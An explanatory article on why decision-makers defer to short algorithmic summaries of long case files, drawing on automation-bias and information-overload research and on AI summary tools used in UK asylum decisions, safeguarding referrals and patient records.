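# Overreliance on condensed algorithmic summaries under information overload

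## Why a short summary can replace a long case file

Judges, doctors, caseworkers and recruiters increasingly see a long case file alongside an algorithmic summary of it, which may be a score, a ranking, a recommendation or a short text. The case file is the full material on which the decision should rest, such as an interview transcript, a patient record or a referral history. Overreliance occurs when someone follows a wrong or incomplete summary even though the file would have revealed the problem. Research on overreliance draws on older work about cockpit automation and consumer choice, some of which predates summaries written by language models by decades.

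In a hypothetical case, a caseworker in a benefits office must decide whether a man with a back injury is fit for work. His file runs to 180 pages of medical letters, forms, employer correspondence and notes of phone calls. At the top of the screen are a four-line generated summary and a score that puts the likelihood that he is fit for work at 70%. The summary mentions that he went back to a warehouse job in March but leaves out a letter on page 140, in which the employer writes that he gave up after nine days. That omission is a fault of the summary, not of the caseworker. The caseworker has twenty files to close by Friday, and reading this one properly would take most of a morning.

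### More material than a person can use

The caseworker has more relevant information than she can process in the time available, a state called information overload. The classic definition, from *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations* (Eppler and Mengis, 2003), is that overload begins when information-processing requirements exceed information-processing capacity, both of which can be measured in time. *Information overload in the information age* (Roetzel, 2018) separates two limits that can cause it. An auditor may have time to read every expense voucher but be unable to take them all in, or there may be too many vouchers to read before the deadline. The caseworker is limited mostly by the deadline, although Roetzel notes that research has concentrated on the limits of the mind.

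The best-known claim about information overload is that decisions improve as a person receives more information, up to a point, and then get worse. This inverted U curve came from psychology in the 1960s. As Hartmann and Weißenberger (2023) recount in *Information overload research in accounting*, Streufert and Schroder had groups play a tactical game about invading an island and varied how much information each group received. They counted how many of a group's decisions built on one another, and this count rose with the amount of information and then fell. The original curve therefore described how much information people integrated, not how good their decisions were, since people can integrate worthless information too.

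Consumer researchers turned the curve into a claim about the quality of choices, which conflicted with the view of consumer advocates and many policy makers of the time that more product information was better. In *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, Jacoby, Speller and Kohn (1974) varied the number of brands and the number of facts about each brand, using three levels of each. People with more information felt more satisfied but chose worse. Jacoby, Speller and Berning (1974) tested 192 housewives in a replication under the same title, and their results tended to confirm that consumers can use only a limited amount of information.

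*Information overload, choice deferral, and moderating role of need for cognition* (Pilli and Mazzon, 2016) describes two flaws that critics soon found in the research by Jacoby's team. First, the team multiplied the number of brands by the number of facts to get a total load, but an extra brand and an extra fact do not burden a person in the same way. Second, and more seriously, the chance of picking the best brand by luck falls as the number of brands grows, from one in four with four brands to one in sixteen with sixteen. Accuracy would therefore drop even if nobody was overloaded.

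In an experiment published in 1982, Malhotra still found overload with 10 or more alternatives or 15 or more attributes. According to Pilli and Mazzon, he had controlled for the number of options, and accuracy levelled off past those thresholds, so the pattern is more like a step than a U. Another team reopened the question in 1987. *Information Overload and the Nonrobustness of Linear Models* (1989), a comment that Eric Johnson co-wrote, showed that that team's method could have produced similar results even if consumers had an unlimited ability to process information.

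The related idea of choice overload, that too many options put people off choosing or leave them less satisfied, also looks weak on average. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) pooled 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found a mean effect of virtually zero, with considerable variation between studies. But that result concerns the number of options, and the caseworker's problem is the length of the file, since she has only two options, to grant or to refuse.

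Accounting research comes closer to her situation, because in many of its experiments people judge a firm's prospects from a growing set of figures. Hartmann and Weißenberger conclude that accuracy is likely to fall past some threshold, but the evidence they review is mixed. Three studies find that accuracy rises and then falls as information increases, others find only a decline, and others find no effect. More consistently, five studies agree that people use a smaller share of the information they receive as the amount grows. In an experiment by Chewning and Harrell, participants who experienced overload used fewer items when the number available rose from six to eight, and were unaware that they did so.

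This last finding is probably the most useful part of the overload literature for understanding summaries. A person with a long file leaves some of it unused, whether or not her decision gets worse, and something has to determine which part.

### What pulls a reader towards the summary

A short summary can replace a long case file partly because of salience, which is how strongly an item draws attention through its position, size, format or simplicity, regardless of its importance. The score is short and prominent at the top of the caseworker's screen, while the employer's letter, which matters more, is on page 140.

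People can process a long case file systematically, by reading and weighing the evidence, or heuristically, by relying on a simple cue or rule of thumb, such as the belief that the system is usually right. Most real decisions mix the two. The distinction comes from research on persuasion, in which Shelly Chaiken studied when people weigh an argument and when they go by who is making it. A score is close to an ideal cue for heuristic processing because it takes a second to read and already looks like an answer.

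The first number or judgment a person sees can also act as an anchor, pulling their final judgment toward it. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (2026) raises this possibility for software that estimates how much of an essay a machine wrote. If a teacher sees "AI content: 87%" before assessing an essay, the figure may influence her judgment even if she knows that such detectors make mistakes. If that is right, it should matter whether people read the summary before or after the file.

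Researchers who study advice often measure its pull with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose the caseworker skims the file before looking at the score and puts the chance that the man is fit for work at 30%. She then sees the score, 70%, and settles on 50%. She has moved 20 of a possible 40 points, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the score and 1 if she had adopted it. The formula is undefined when the score equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is then zero. It also requires an initial estimate, which an official whose screen opens with the score may never form, so the measure is easier to use in a laboratory than in an office.

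A weight of 0.5 is evidence of deference, which means following an algorithm's output whether it is right or wrong, but it is not yet evidence of a mistake. If the man can work, the caseworker was right to move towards the score and should have moved further. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) uses "overreliance" only for agreement with an AI that is wrong, and "underreliance" for failure to accept an output that is correct.

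When there is a case file, overreliance also requires that the file would have revealed the error. If the employer had never sent the letter, a caseworker who refused the claim would be wrong, but reading the file would not have prevented the mistake. An override, a decision that departs from what the output suggests, is not in itself a sign of good judgment. Hartmann and Weißenberger point to research on "algorithm aversion", in which people decline to use models that outperform human judgment.

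Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error. A caseworker makes a commission error if she follows wrong advice, for example by refusing a claim because of a misleading score. She makes an omission error if she fails to act because the system did not prompt her, for example by not ordering a medical assessment when the file clearly shows that one is needed.

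Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, looked for such errors with a basic flight simulator. The eighty participants were students, not pilots, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Half flew with a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions, and half with the instruments alone. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who flew without it did better.

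Professionals make the same kind of mistake. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

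The experimenters simulated the AI and set its error rate themselves, so these percentages do not carry over to actual clinics. But length cannot be the only cause of overreliance, because many of the radiologists followed the wrong suggestion even though they had a whole mammogram in front of them and not a 180-page file to read.

### When reading the file is worth the trouble

Some explanations attribute overreliance to the reader, who takes a mental shortcut or trusts the machine too much. Philosophers still debate these accounts, as Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) do in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose between doing a task alone, checking the machine's output and simply relying on it. They weigh the mental effort and time against what they would gain, though they may not be conscious of doing so. Everyday behaviour gives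 the idea some support, since people rarely send a suggested auto-reply to an important email from their boss. The group's own experiments also support it, as overreliance fell when explanations were easier to check or accuracy paid better.

The idea has roots in research on decision aids from the early 1990s by Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat. As Vardi and Sedoc (2026) describe it in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, this research showed that besides supplying information, an aid changes how much effort each way of deciding takes, and so changes how people search for information and use it. In the benefits office, the summary makes it much easier not to read the file, because the caseworker now has something to decide on without opening it. The file itself is no harder to read than before.

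A simple rule of expected value can express the part of this choice that concerns verification, the checking of a summary against its case file. Reading the file pays if

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the summary is wrong, *d* the chance that reading reveals the error, *L* the cost of the error if it stands, and *c* the cost of reading. With invented numbers, let *p* be 0.05, *d* 0.8 and *L* 1,000. The left side comes to 40. A caseworker whose cost of reading is 30 reads the file. Then her backlog grows, each hour on this file keeps more people waiting, and her cost doubles to 60. Now she does not read it. The summary is exactly as likely to be wrong as before, and the claimant stands to lose exactly as much. At the higher cost, the summary would have to be wrong more than 7.5% of the time before reading paid again.

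The rule's result also depends on who bears the loss. Most of the 1,000 falls on the man whose benefit stops. Suppose the caseworker bears only 50 of it, perhaps as the risk of a reprimand after an appeal. The left side of the rule is then 2 for her, and she skips the file even in a quiet week. That may be sensible for her and bad for him, without any bias or laziness on her part. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of 74 papers with a focus on healthcare, lists emphasizing users' accountability among the measures that may reduce automation bias. Accountability shifts some of the loss, *L*, back onto the reader.

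The rule has limits. The caseworker does not know *p*, and checking some summaries is one of the few ways to learn it, so if she stops checking, she also stops getting the evidence that might make her start again. Reading is also rarely all or nothing. A quick skim takes less time but lowers *d*, because it may well miss page 140. Finally, the rule describes an incentive rather than how people actually think, and anchoring could still bias a reader who has every reason to check and does so.

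### What condensing discards and what it gains

The form of a summary partly determines how hard its errors are to catch. A score of 70% gives the caseworker a level but none of the reasons for it, so she cannot tell whether the warehouse job counted for a lot or for nothing. A ranking omits the level too. If the office lists its claimants from most to least fit for work, she can see that this man ranks above the next one but not by how much, and someone ranks first even if no one on the list can work.

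A bare recommendation to refuse doesn't show how close the decision was, since estimates of 51% and 99% can both produce it. Whoever set the cut-off between "grant" and "refuse" has already decided how to trade wrongful refusals against wrongful payments. A generated summary keeps some of the reasons, which makes it more useful and possibly harder to doubt. Four fluent lines look complete even when they leave out the employer's letter, and they may also include a statement that appears nowhere in the file.

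Still, a summary is meant to leave things out, and doing so can improve decisions. Hartmann and Weißenberger present an analysis by the accounting researcher Errol Iselin that separates relevant from irrelevant items. Relevant items reduce uncertainty, with diminishing returns, but each also takes capacity to process. Even the first irrelevant item does harm, because the reader has to filter it out. Much of any 180-page file is likely to be covering letters and duplicate forms. Removing only those would help the caseworker, but a summary that also leaves out the employer's letter may leave her worse off than she was with the full file.

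An old experiment provides some evidence that summaries can improve decisions. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Information Overload in a Production Environment*, Chervany and Dickson (1974) had 22 graduate business students spend a weekend planning production in a computer simulation. Students who received the data as simple descriptive statistics made better decisions than those who received it in standard formats. They also took longer and felt less confident, which suggests that a short form does not always lead to hasty decisions. The evidence is thin, because the group was small and Hartmann and Weißenberger record the difference in decision quality as not statistically significant.

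The case is stronger in medicine, where Goddard and colleagues report that most research shows better overall performance with decision-support systems, even though the systems introduce new errors. A summary can therefore cause some overreliance and still do more good than harm. The fair comparison is with a caseworker who has eleven files left late on a Thursday and, without a summary, would probably skim them.

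### Three questions for real deployments

People given a summary may rely on it alone or go on to open the full file. A high rate of agreement with the summary does not show which they did, because people who read the file carefully will also agree with a summary that is right.

The cost rule predicts that people will defer more when they have more material than they can process, provided the backlog makes reading more burdensome and nothing else changes. The mammogram experiment suggests that they may defer a good deal even without a long file.

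Linking each line of the summary to its page in the file would make checking easier, and showing the file first might reduce the caseworker's anchoring on the summary. But a link to the page about the March job would not lead her to the letter on page 140, and a display that made her doubt every summary would also lead her to disregard the good ones.

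## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

Since April 2026, officials who decide asylum claims for the Home Office, the British interior ministry, have had a tool that generates a short summary of a claimant's interview. Like the caseworker in the benefits office, they have long files and little time, but a wrong refusal can send someone back to a country where they face persecution.

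Claimants set out their case in a detailed interview, which the Home Office usually records and transcribes. The official who decides the claim may not be the one who asked the questions. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the British digital rights group Open Rights Group commissioned from three barristers, describes two stages in the decision. The official first decides whether the claimant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or a political opinion, that would make them fear persecution, and whether they do fear it. The official then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood that the claimant would face persecution on return and lack protection from it. Both stages depend heavily on detail. In one leading case, Lord Justice Sedley held that "everything capable of having a bearing has to be given the weight" it is due.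 A passing remark about a cousin's arrest, late in a transcript, may therefore count as much as the opening account.

### How the two tools work

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to write concise summaries of asylum interview transcripts for decision-makers. These transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The tool is meant to reduce officials' mental load and help them get to know a case or return to one they have put aside. The summary is new prose rather than copied passages, and in the pilot it did not show where in the transcript each point came from.

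Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), which reports on a six-month investigation, identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. That model dates from 2024, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what newer models would do. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt, the standing instructions for what the model should look for and how it should write it up. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the prompt calls for every threat a claimant describes or only the main ones.

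The legal opinion lists several ways such a summary can go wrong. The model may invent facts, neglect the middle of a long text, miss what a speaker implies, or perform worse with cultures that its mostly English training data covers thinly. The list comes from general research on language models rather than tests of the Home Office's tool, but each problem could plausibly arise with an interview that a frightened person gave through an interpreter.

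A separate tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises Home Office notes on conditions in the claimant's country. Officials type questions into a chat window, for example about violence against gay men in a particular place. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) calls the results "summaries of summaries", because the notes already condense other material. Users in the pilot reported that the tool provided sufficient information and references for 82% of queries, so the legal opinion appears to be wrong in assuming that it, like the summariser, gives no sources. The Home Office also designed the tool so that officials still need to open the full country note, and limited its functions partly to avoid overreliance.

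### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tried each tool in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available rather than because they represented the whole service. In each pilot, some officials used the tool while a smaller group worked without it, and both groups logged information about every case.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
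| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Logged cases with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Logged cases without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |

The 23-minute saving cut the time spent reviewing a transcript by 32%, which implies that officials without a summary spent about 72 minutes and those with one about 49. Officials reported the times themselves, and the Home Office warns that people may misremember in such reports.

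Of the 26 people who answered the survey, 77% felt that the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% would have kept using it, but only 42% (11 officials) felt that it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the information they received, which would be six people if the figure comes from the same survey. A second survey, after the autumn phase, drew six replies, which the Home Office left out of its analysis.

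Some officials told interviewers that the summaries saved them little time because they gave no source references. The designers had left these out to keep the pilot technically simple. The complaint is mildly reassuring because these officials had presumably tried to check the summaries against the transcripts, but the pilot does not show how many others never tried.

### Whether the summaries affected decisions

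The Home Office concluded that the summariser "did not impact on decision quality" and that users did not feel it influenced their decisions. The pilot could establish little of this, mainly because the department removed summaries it judged faulty before decision-makers saw them. Technical specialists read every summary, judged 9% to be inaccurate or missing information, and sent those cases through the ordinary process.

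Removing the outputs that specialists knew to be wrong or incomplete was a sensible way to protect claimants, but it left the pilot with little chance of detecting overreliance. A decision-maker who read only the summary would usually have reached the same conclusion as one who checked every line. The screening may even have taught users to trust the tool, much as the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment did for its radiologists.

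The department looked for overreliance by asking the 11 interviewees. None thought the summary had swayed them or could have, because it "does not replace any stage in the process". People can underestimate how much a summary sways them, so their answers are weak evidence either way. Completing every stage also doesn't rule out influence, because an official can still read the transcript with the summary's version of events in mind and pay less attention to anything it left out.

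The evidence on quality came from a "dip-sample", a spot check of some decisions from each group. A similar proportion passed in both groups, and reviewers did not link any of the failures to the tool. The Home Office does not give the sample size. If reviewers had checked 50 decisions in each group and about half had passed, chance alone could easily have produced a gap of nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. A check of that size could rule out a very large drop in quality, but it could easily miss occasional wrong refusals caused by a missing fact.

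*An inspection of asylum casework*, by the chief inspector of borders and immigration, John Tuckett (2026), reports results from the same quality system, Calibre, for April 2024 to March 2025. Reviewers rated 51% of sampled decisions satisfactory, against a target of 75%. They rated another 42% unsatisfactory but probably right in outcome, and 7% unsatisfactory and wrong. "No impact on quality" therefore means that about half of decisions fell short, with no visible difference whether or not AI was used.

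The barristers object that the Home Office used Calibre only to compare how often the two groups reached the same outcome, when it should have measured how well the tools picked out the material facts. This is probably unfair, since Calibre's graders look for errors and serious omissions in the reasoning as well as a wrong result, but the suggestion is a good one. The pilots did not test this directly. A direct test would take transcripts in which experts had marked the material facts, give some officials a summary with one of those facts missing, and count how many noticed.

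The Home Office insists that its tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". Open Rights Group finds this hard to reconcile with the tool's purpose of saving time. The barristers ask how it could save any if officials must read the whole transcript carefully to confirm the summary. Sam Illingworth's newsletter post *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) goes further and argues that the tool saves time only if the summary replaces the record.

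That goes too far. A reader who already knows the outline of a story gets through the full version faster, and officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher that oriented them to the basis of the claim. They still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, so the typical user cannot have relied on the summary alone. But a third less time is a lot to attribute to faster reading, and some of the reduction may well come from pages that officials skimmed or skipped. A log of which pages they opened, and for how long, would largely settle the question.

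### From pilot to everyday use

The policy search tool reached all asylum decision-makers by July 2025, but the summariser took longer. Alex Norris (2026), the minister then responsible for asylum, gave the pilot's figures on 20 April in *Asylum*, a reply to a parliamentary question about error rates, and said that the department had not yet rolled out the summariser. Eight days later, in another answer headed *Asylum*, Norris (2026) reported that it had gone live on 27 April. He said that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted in support of it.

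If officials read the file, as Norris describes, they can catch a bad summary. But their duty to read the file does not include comparing the summary with it, and *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) criticises the department for this omission. If a decision is plausible, a later quality check is also unlikely to show whether the official read page 38 or only the summary's sentence about it.

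Decision-makers' working conditions tempt them to skip reading. Of the 252 who answered the chief inspector's survey in the summer of 2025, 84% thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, 2% thought managers prioritised its quality, and 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. Decision-makers typically left the job after about 11 months. In terms of the rule for when reading is worthwhile, reading is a heavy burden for these officials, while the claimant bears most of the loss from an error.

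In the same survey, 56% of respondents had not used any AI tool for decisions or interviews, even though the policy search tool had reached every unit a month earlier. The policy search tool had been used by 38%, and only six people had used the summariser, which was still months from its full launch. Among those who gave a view on their AI tools, about half agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, and 15% disagreed. On productivity, 40% saw a benefit and 28% saw none. Tuckett found the policy search tool's effectiveness and reliability to be "varied". He also found evidence that staff had inappropriately used Copilot and ChatGPT, which were not approved, in decision letters and interviews.

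### How often the live summaries fail

Once the summariser went live, the specialists checked a sample of summaries instead of reading every one first. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an account of the October investigation, reports that they examined 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and that 22% failed. Illingworth, drawing on the Home Office's reply to a freedom of information request, reports that 139 passed and 45 failed. The other 19 were presumably flagged, since flagged summaries go to a second review along with the failures. Reviewers examined 56 summaries at that second stage and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample.

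The failure rate in the sample is therefore between 15% and 22%, depending on which review one trusts. If the specialists picked their 203 summaries at random, the higher figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Open Rights Group stresses that the error rate is higher than in the pilot, where specialists removed 9% of summaries. This comparison is less reliable than it appears because the definition of failure changed. In the pilot, a summary could fail for missing information. In live use, according to the reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a score of 2 or below for factual consistency.

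Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the interview's most important facts, but a bad relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. A reviewer might still mark a summary with a glaring gap as not useful, but an otherwise clear and accurate summary that is missing a single fact could pass. This is the fault a busy reader is least likely to notice. The published rate may understate how often summaries leave out something that matters, while the usefulness test may fail some summaries that the pilot's specialists would have passed.

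Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked just 0.3% of summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, so this figure assumes one for each of roughly 70,000 cases over four months. If the real number were a quarter of that, the share would be about 1.2%. Such a small share can still be a useful sample, because the precision of an estimate depends mostly on the number of summaries checked and hardly at all on their share of the total. The more serious consequence of checking so few is that nearly every faulty summary now reaches a decision-maker, whereas in the pilot the specialists stopped the ones they found.

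Decision-makers can report bad summaries to a feedback inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool had produced only 10,000 summaries in that time, a 15% failure rate would mean 1,500 faulty ones. Officials may have noticed the faults and relied on the transcript without reporting them, or they may have ignored the summaries altogether. So few reports would also be expected if few officials were checking the summaries. The report count is the closest thing to field evidence on verification from the rollout, but it is consistent with almost any explanation.

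The policy search tool gets even less scrutiny. In April, Norris said specialists were still testing it, but in August his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that the testing had stopped.

Open Rights Group doubts that the tools have made the system faster either. It calculates that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. These figures make it hard to argue that the summariser visibly increased output, but they do not show that it slowed anyone down. For instance, one would expect fewer decisions with fewer cases waiting, and the number of undecided cases had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025.

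### What claimants know, and what the law may require

Claimants can obtain the transcript and recording of their interview, but they do not see the summary. Turley wrote in August 2026 that they "are not specifically told AI has been used in the consideration of their claim". Claimants therefore cannot check the summary for errors, although they are the people most likely to notice that it has left out a beating or got a date wrong.

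The barristers think the Home Office is likely to be acting unlawfully by not telling claimants that it uses AI. In their view, fairness requires it to tell claimants how it uses AI and to show them the summaries. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes them as saying that this requirement is strongest for the interview summaries, which claimants are well placed to correct. They also conclude that the Home Office will breach data protection law if the tool produces inaccurate summaries of personal data.

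Most of the opinion's other conclusions are conditional. If a decision-maker relies on a summary at the expense of the transcript, and the summary omits something relevant, there is a "significant risk" that the decision fails to take account of relevant evidence. If the summary contains a mistake, the decision may rest on an error of fact. The department also has a duty to make adequate enquiries into how accurate its tools are and how they affect decisions. Alsherif and Deen summarise these conclusions as a claim that the tools are likely unlawful, which is broader than the opinion's own list of conclusions. An official who reads the whole transcript carefully would avoid many of the legal problems, though the duty to inform the claimant would remain. A campaigning group paid for the opinion, which is an argument rather than a judgment, and a court might disagree with it.

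The barristers also ask why the Home Office needs a summary at all. A tool could instead index the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which the claimant describes torture, and leave the official to read them. An index can miss a paragraph too, but it doesn't contain enough for an official to decide the claim without opening the file.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the Home Office's claims. The department told Parliament that it had not followed the AI Playbook, the government's guide to using AI, and cited the pilots to explain why, although the Playbook came out before either tool's full rollout. In a third answer headed *Asylum*, the junior minister Mike Tapp (2026) could not confirm whether the department would publish its data protection assessments, and Open Rights Group has since obtained only redacted versions. The Information Commissioner ruled in the ICO's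 *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department could withhold further information requested about how it evaluated the pilots. Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms. According to Illingworth, the department says that development began before registration became compulsory and that it is completing the records retrospectively.

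No independent audit is planned, but an inspection is possible. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays that the chief inspector's office has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it draws up next year's inspection topics. The Home Office said that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation". It also repeated its commitment to publish updated evaluations of the rollout.

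### Summaries of safeguarding referrals

The Disclosure and Barring Service, another British public body, has also put a summary at the top of the file but made it easier to check. The service keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Employers and others refer people to it, and a team of about 16 caseworkers takes a first look at each referral. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the new summary tool, using the official transparency record the service published in October 2026.

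When a caseworker first opens a case submitted through the online portal, the system attaches an AI-generated summary. Each point in the summary cites its source document; the Home Office's pilot version lacked these citations. The record lists overreliance as a risk and requires caseworkers to review the source material themselves, with training, management oversight and quality checks as further safeguards. The team handles about 1,200 cases a month, or roughly 75 per caseworker, which is three or four each working day.

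The service tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages, and then on about 140 real cases, but it has published no accuracy figure. Automated checks test whether the summary's statements follow from the passages the system retrieved from the file but, as Illingworth points out, not whether it retrieved the right passages. A summary could therefore miss an important page and still have working citations and pass every check.

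The two kinds of mistake also differ in how likely they are to be noticed. Before barring anyone, the service sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so a person wronged by a bad summary has a chance to object. If the summary omits the worst allegation and the caseworker closes the referral, the person referred has no reason to complain, and nobody else may look at the file again.

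## AI summaries of patient records

Hospitals and clinics have begun giving doctors similar summaries. Medical researchers have measured some things that the two British agencies have not published, such as how often readers don't open the file and how accurate they are in those cases.

Doctors have too much to read. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that clinical notes grew 60% longer over a decade and that clinicians spend more than five minutes reviewing a single patient's chart. A patient with a chronic illness can accumulate hundreds or even thousands of notes by many authors, with some of the contents duplicated or out of date. The doctor who admits such a patient to hospital has often never met them.

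### How a record becomes a summary

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for summarizing the records of patients arriving at hospital with heart failure. The researchers first selected the most recent discharge summary, admission note, outpatient note and heart ultrasound report. GPT-4o then read each note separately and extracted details on a fixed list of topics, such as past heart procedures and doses of diuretics, the drugs that remove excess fluid. The software grouped these details by topic and kept the date and type of each detail's source note. Finally, GPT-4o turned the grouped details into a readable summary, with instructions to point out where notes disagreed and to list its sources at the bottom.

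Information can be lost at each of these steps. If a bad reaction to a drug is mentioned only in a clinic letter from 2016, and nobody selects that letter, the information never reaches the model. Extraction drops any fact outside the list of topics, and the final rewriting can lose details that extraction kept. A better model would therefore prevent only some of the omissions.

Kahl and colleagues studied a commercial tool designed differently in these respects. Epic, a large American supplier of record systems, had built it into the patient record. Users could select notes from the patient's list. The tool applied the same prompt in every department, although an emergency physician and a family doctor look for different things. It ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process, including both the notes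 and the summary. One physician complained that this left room for just two notes. Newer models accept far longer texts, so this limit has largely disappeared.

### When physicians read only the summary

Verma and colleagues tested their heart-failure summaries on eight physicians from two Boston hospitals. Each physician reviewed the same eight patients and answered 19 questions about each, such as whether the patient had had a heart ultrasound in the last six months. They alternated between using the record alone and the record with a summary, and the order of the patients varied. They had up to 30 minutes per patient and were told to be as accurate and efficient as they would be at work. They noted their source for each answer and were supposed to say if they had opened the record at any point, even just to check the summary.

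When they had a summary, the physicians relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. The published percentages are consistent with 29 completed questionnaires, which would make this about 383 of 551 answers. The physicians reported their own sources, so the true figure could differ somewhat.

The summaries do not seem to have made physicians' answers less accurate. Physicians with a summary answered 86.7% of questions correctly, compared with 88.1% for those with only the record, a difference that chance could easily explain. Answers that came from the summary alone were right 88.0% of the time, compared with 86.4% when physicians went to the record. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the physicians decided for themselves when the summary was enough, and they may have trusted it mostly on easy questions. The first comparison avoids this problem, but it is based on few questionnaires.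 By a rough calculation, its margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a five-point drop in accuracy.

The physicians relied on the summary alone more often for some questions than for others. They used only the summary for 82.7% of answers about heart procedures, and for the same share of answers about valve disease and about "dry weight", a patient's weight without excess fluid. The share was 51.7% for diuretic doses and lowest, at 27.6%, for reasons not to give ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that readers find it easier to accept a fact stated in a summary than to accept that a fact is missing from the record because the summary doesn't mention it.

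Overreliance explains at most about 46 errors, the number of wrong answers that came from the summary alone. Some of these may have come from misreading a correct summary. The record could in principle have corrected them all, since two members of the team had compiled the correct answers from the records with no time limit. But physicians who opened the record made mistakes at least as often. In the rule for when reading is worthwhile, *d*, the chance that reading reveals an error, was therefore well below 1 for these busy readers. As with the asylum tool, a direct test would need planted errors, like the deliberately wrong alerts in experiments on electronic prescribing.

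Having a summary saved little time on average. Physicians took 9.45 minutes per patient with one and 10.30 without, and again chance could explain the gap. Physicians who relied more on the summary finished sooner, even after the team adjusted for practice and for differences between physicians. But the analysis did not account for differences between patients, so some of the effect may reflect simple cases that were both quick to review and easy to summarize.

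All eight physicians said they were likely to use such summaries at work, and seven expected to save time. Doctors may overestimate this benefit. TechTarget reports that in a 2026 pilot of AI-drafted discharge summaries at Stanford, more than 65% of clinicians felt they had saved time, though the measurements were less favorable.

A few of the Boston physicians relied too little on the summaries, disregarding them entirely after noticing what seemed to be small inaccuracies. This may have reduced the average time saved.

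### What summaries leave out

The Boston study covers how physicians used summaries more than what was wrong with them. Kahl and colleagues report more on the problems. They asked ten physicians at UC San Diego Health, six from emergency medicine and four from primary care, to try the Epic tool on recent patient records in a test version of the system. In August and September 2024 the physicians rated 208 summaries and wrote comments on 147 of them. Two reviewers then sorted the comments by theme.

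The most common theme was praise, with 71 instances, followed by missing information with 46 and complaints about technical restrictions, such as the token limit, with 27. Confusing information came up 20 times, and invented or wrong information only five times. One summary omitted that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had processed. Another left out premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual syndrome, even though doctors had changed the patient's medication because of it.

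These counts are not error rates, because comments were optional, one comment could raise several themes, and ten people's habits shaped the totals. The ratio of missing to invented information also varies widely between studies. Kahl and colleagues cite an evaluation of 100 AI-written emergency summaries, 47% of which left out something clinically relevant. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds that 42% of those summaries contained invented material, though the average potential for harm was low. In a third study, of 450 clinical notes, the omission rate was 3.45% and the invention rate was 1.47%. Omissions are more common in all three studies, but the ratio is nine to one in San Diego and nearly even in the emergency summaries.

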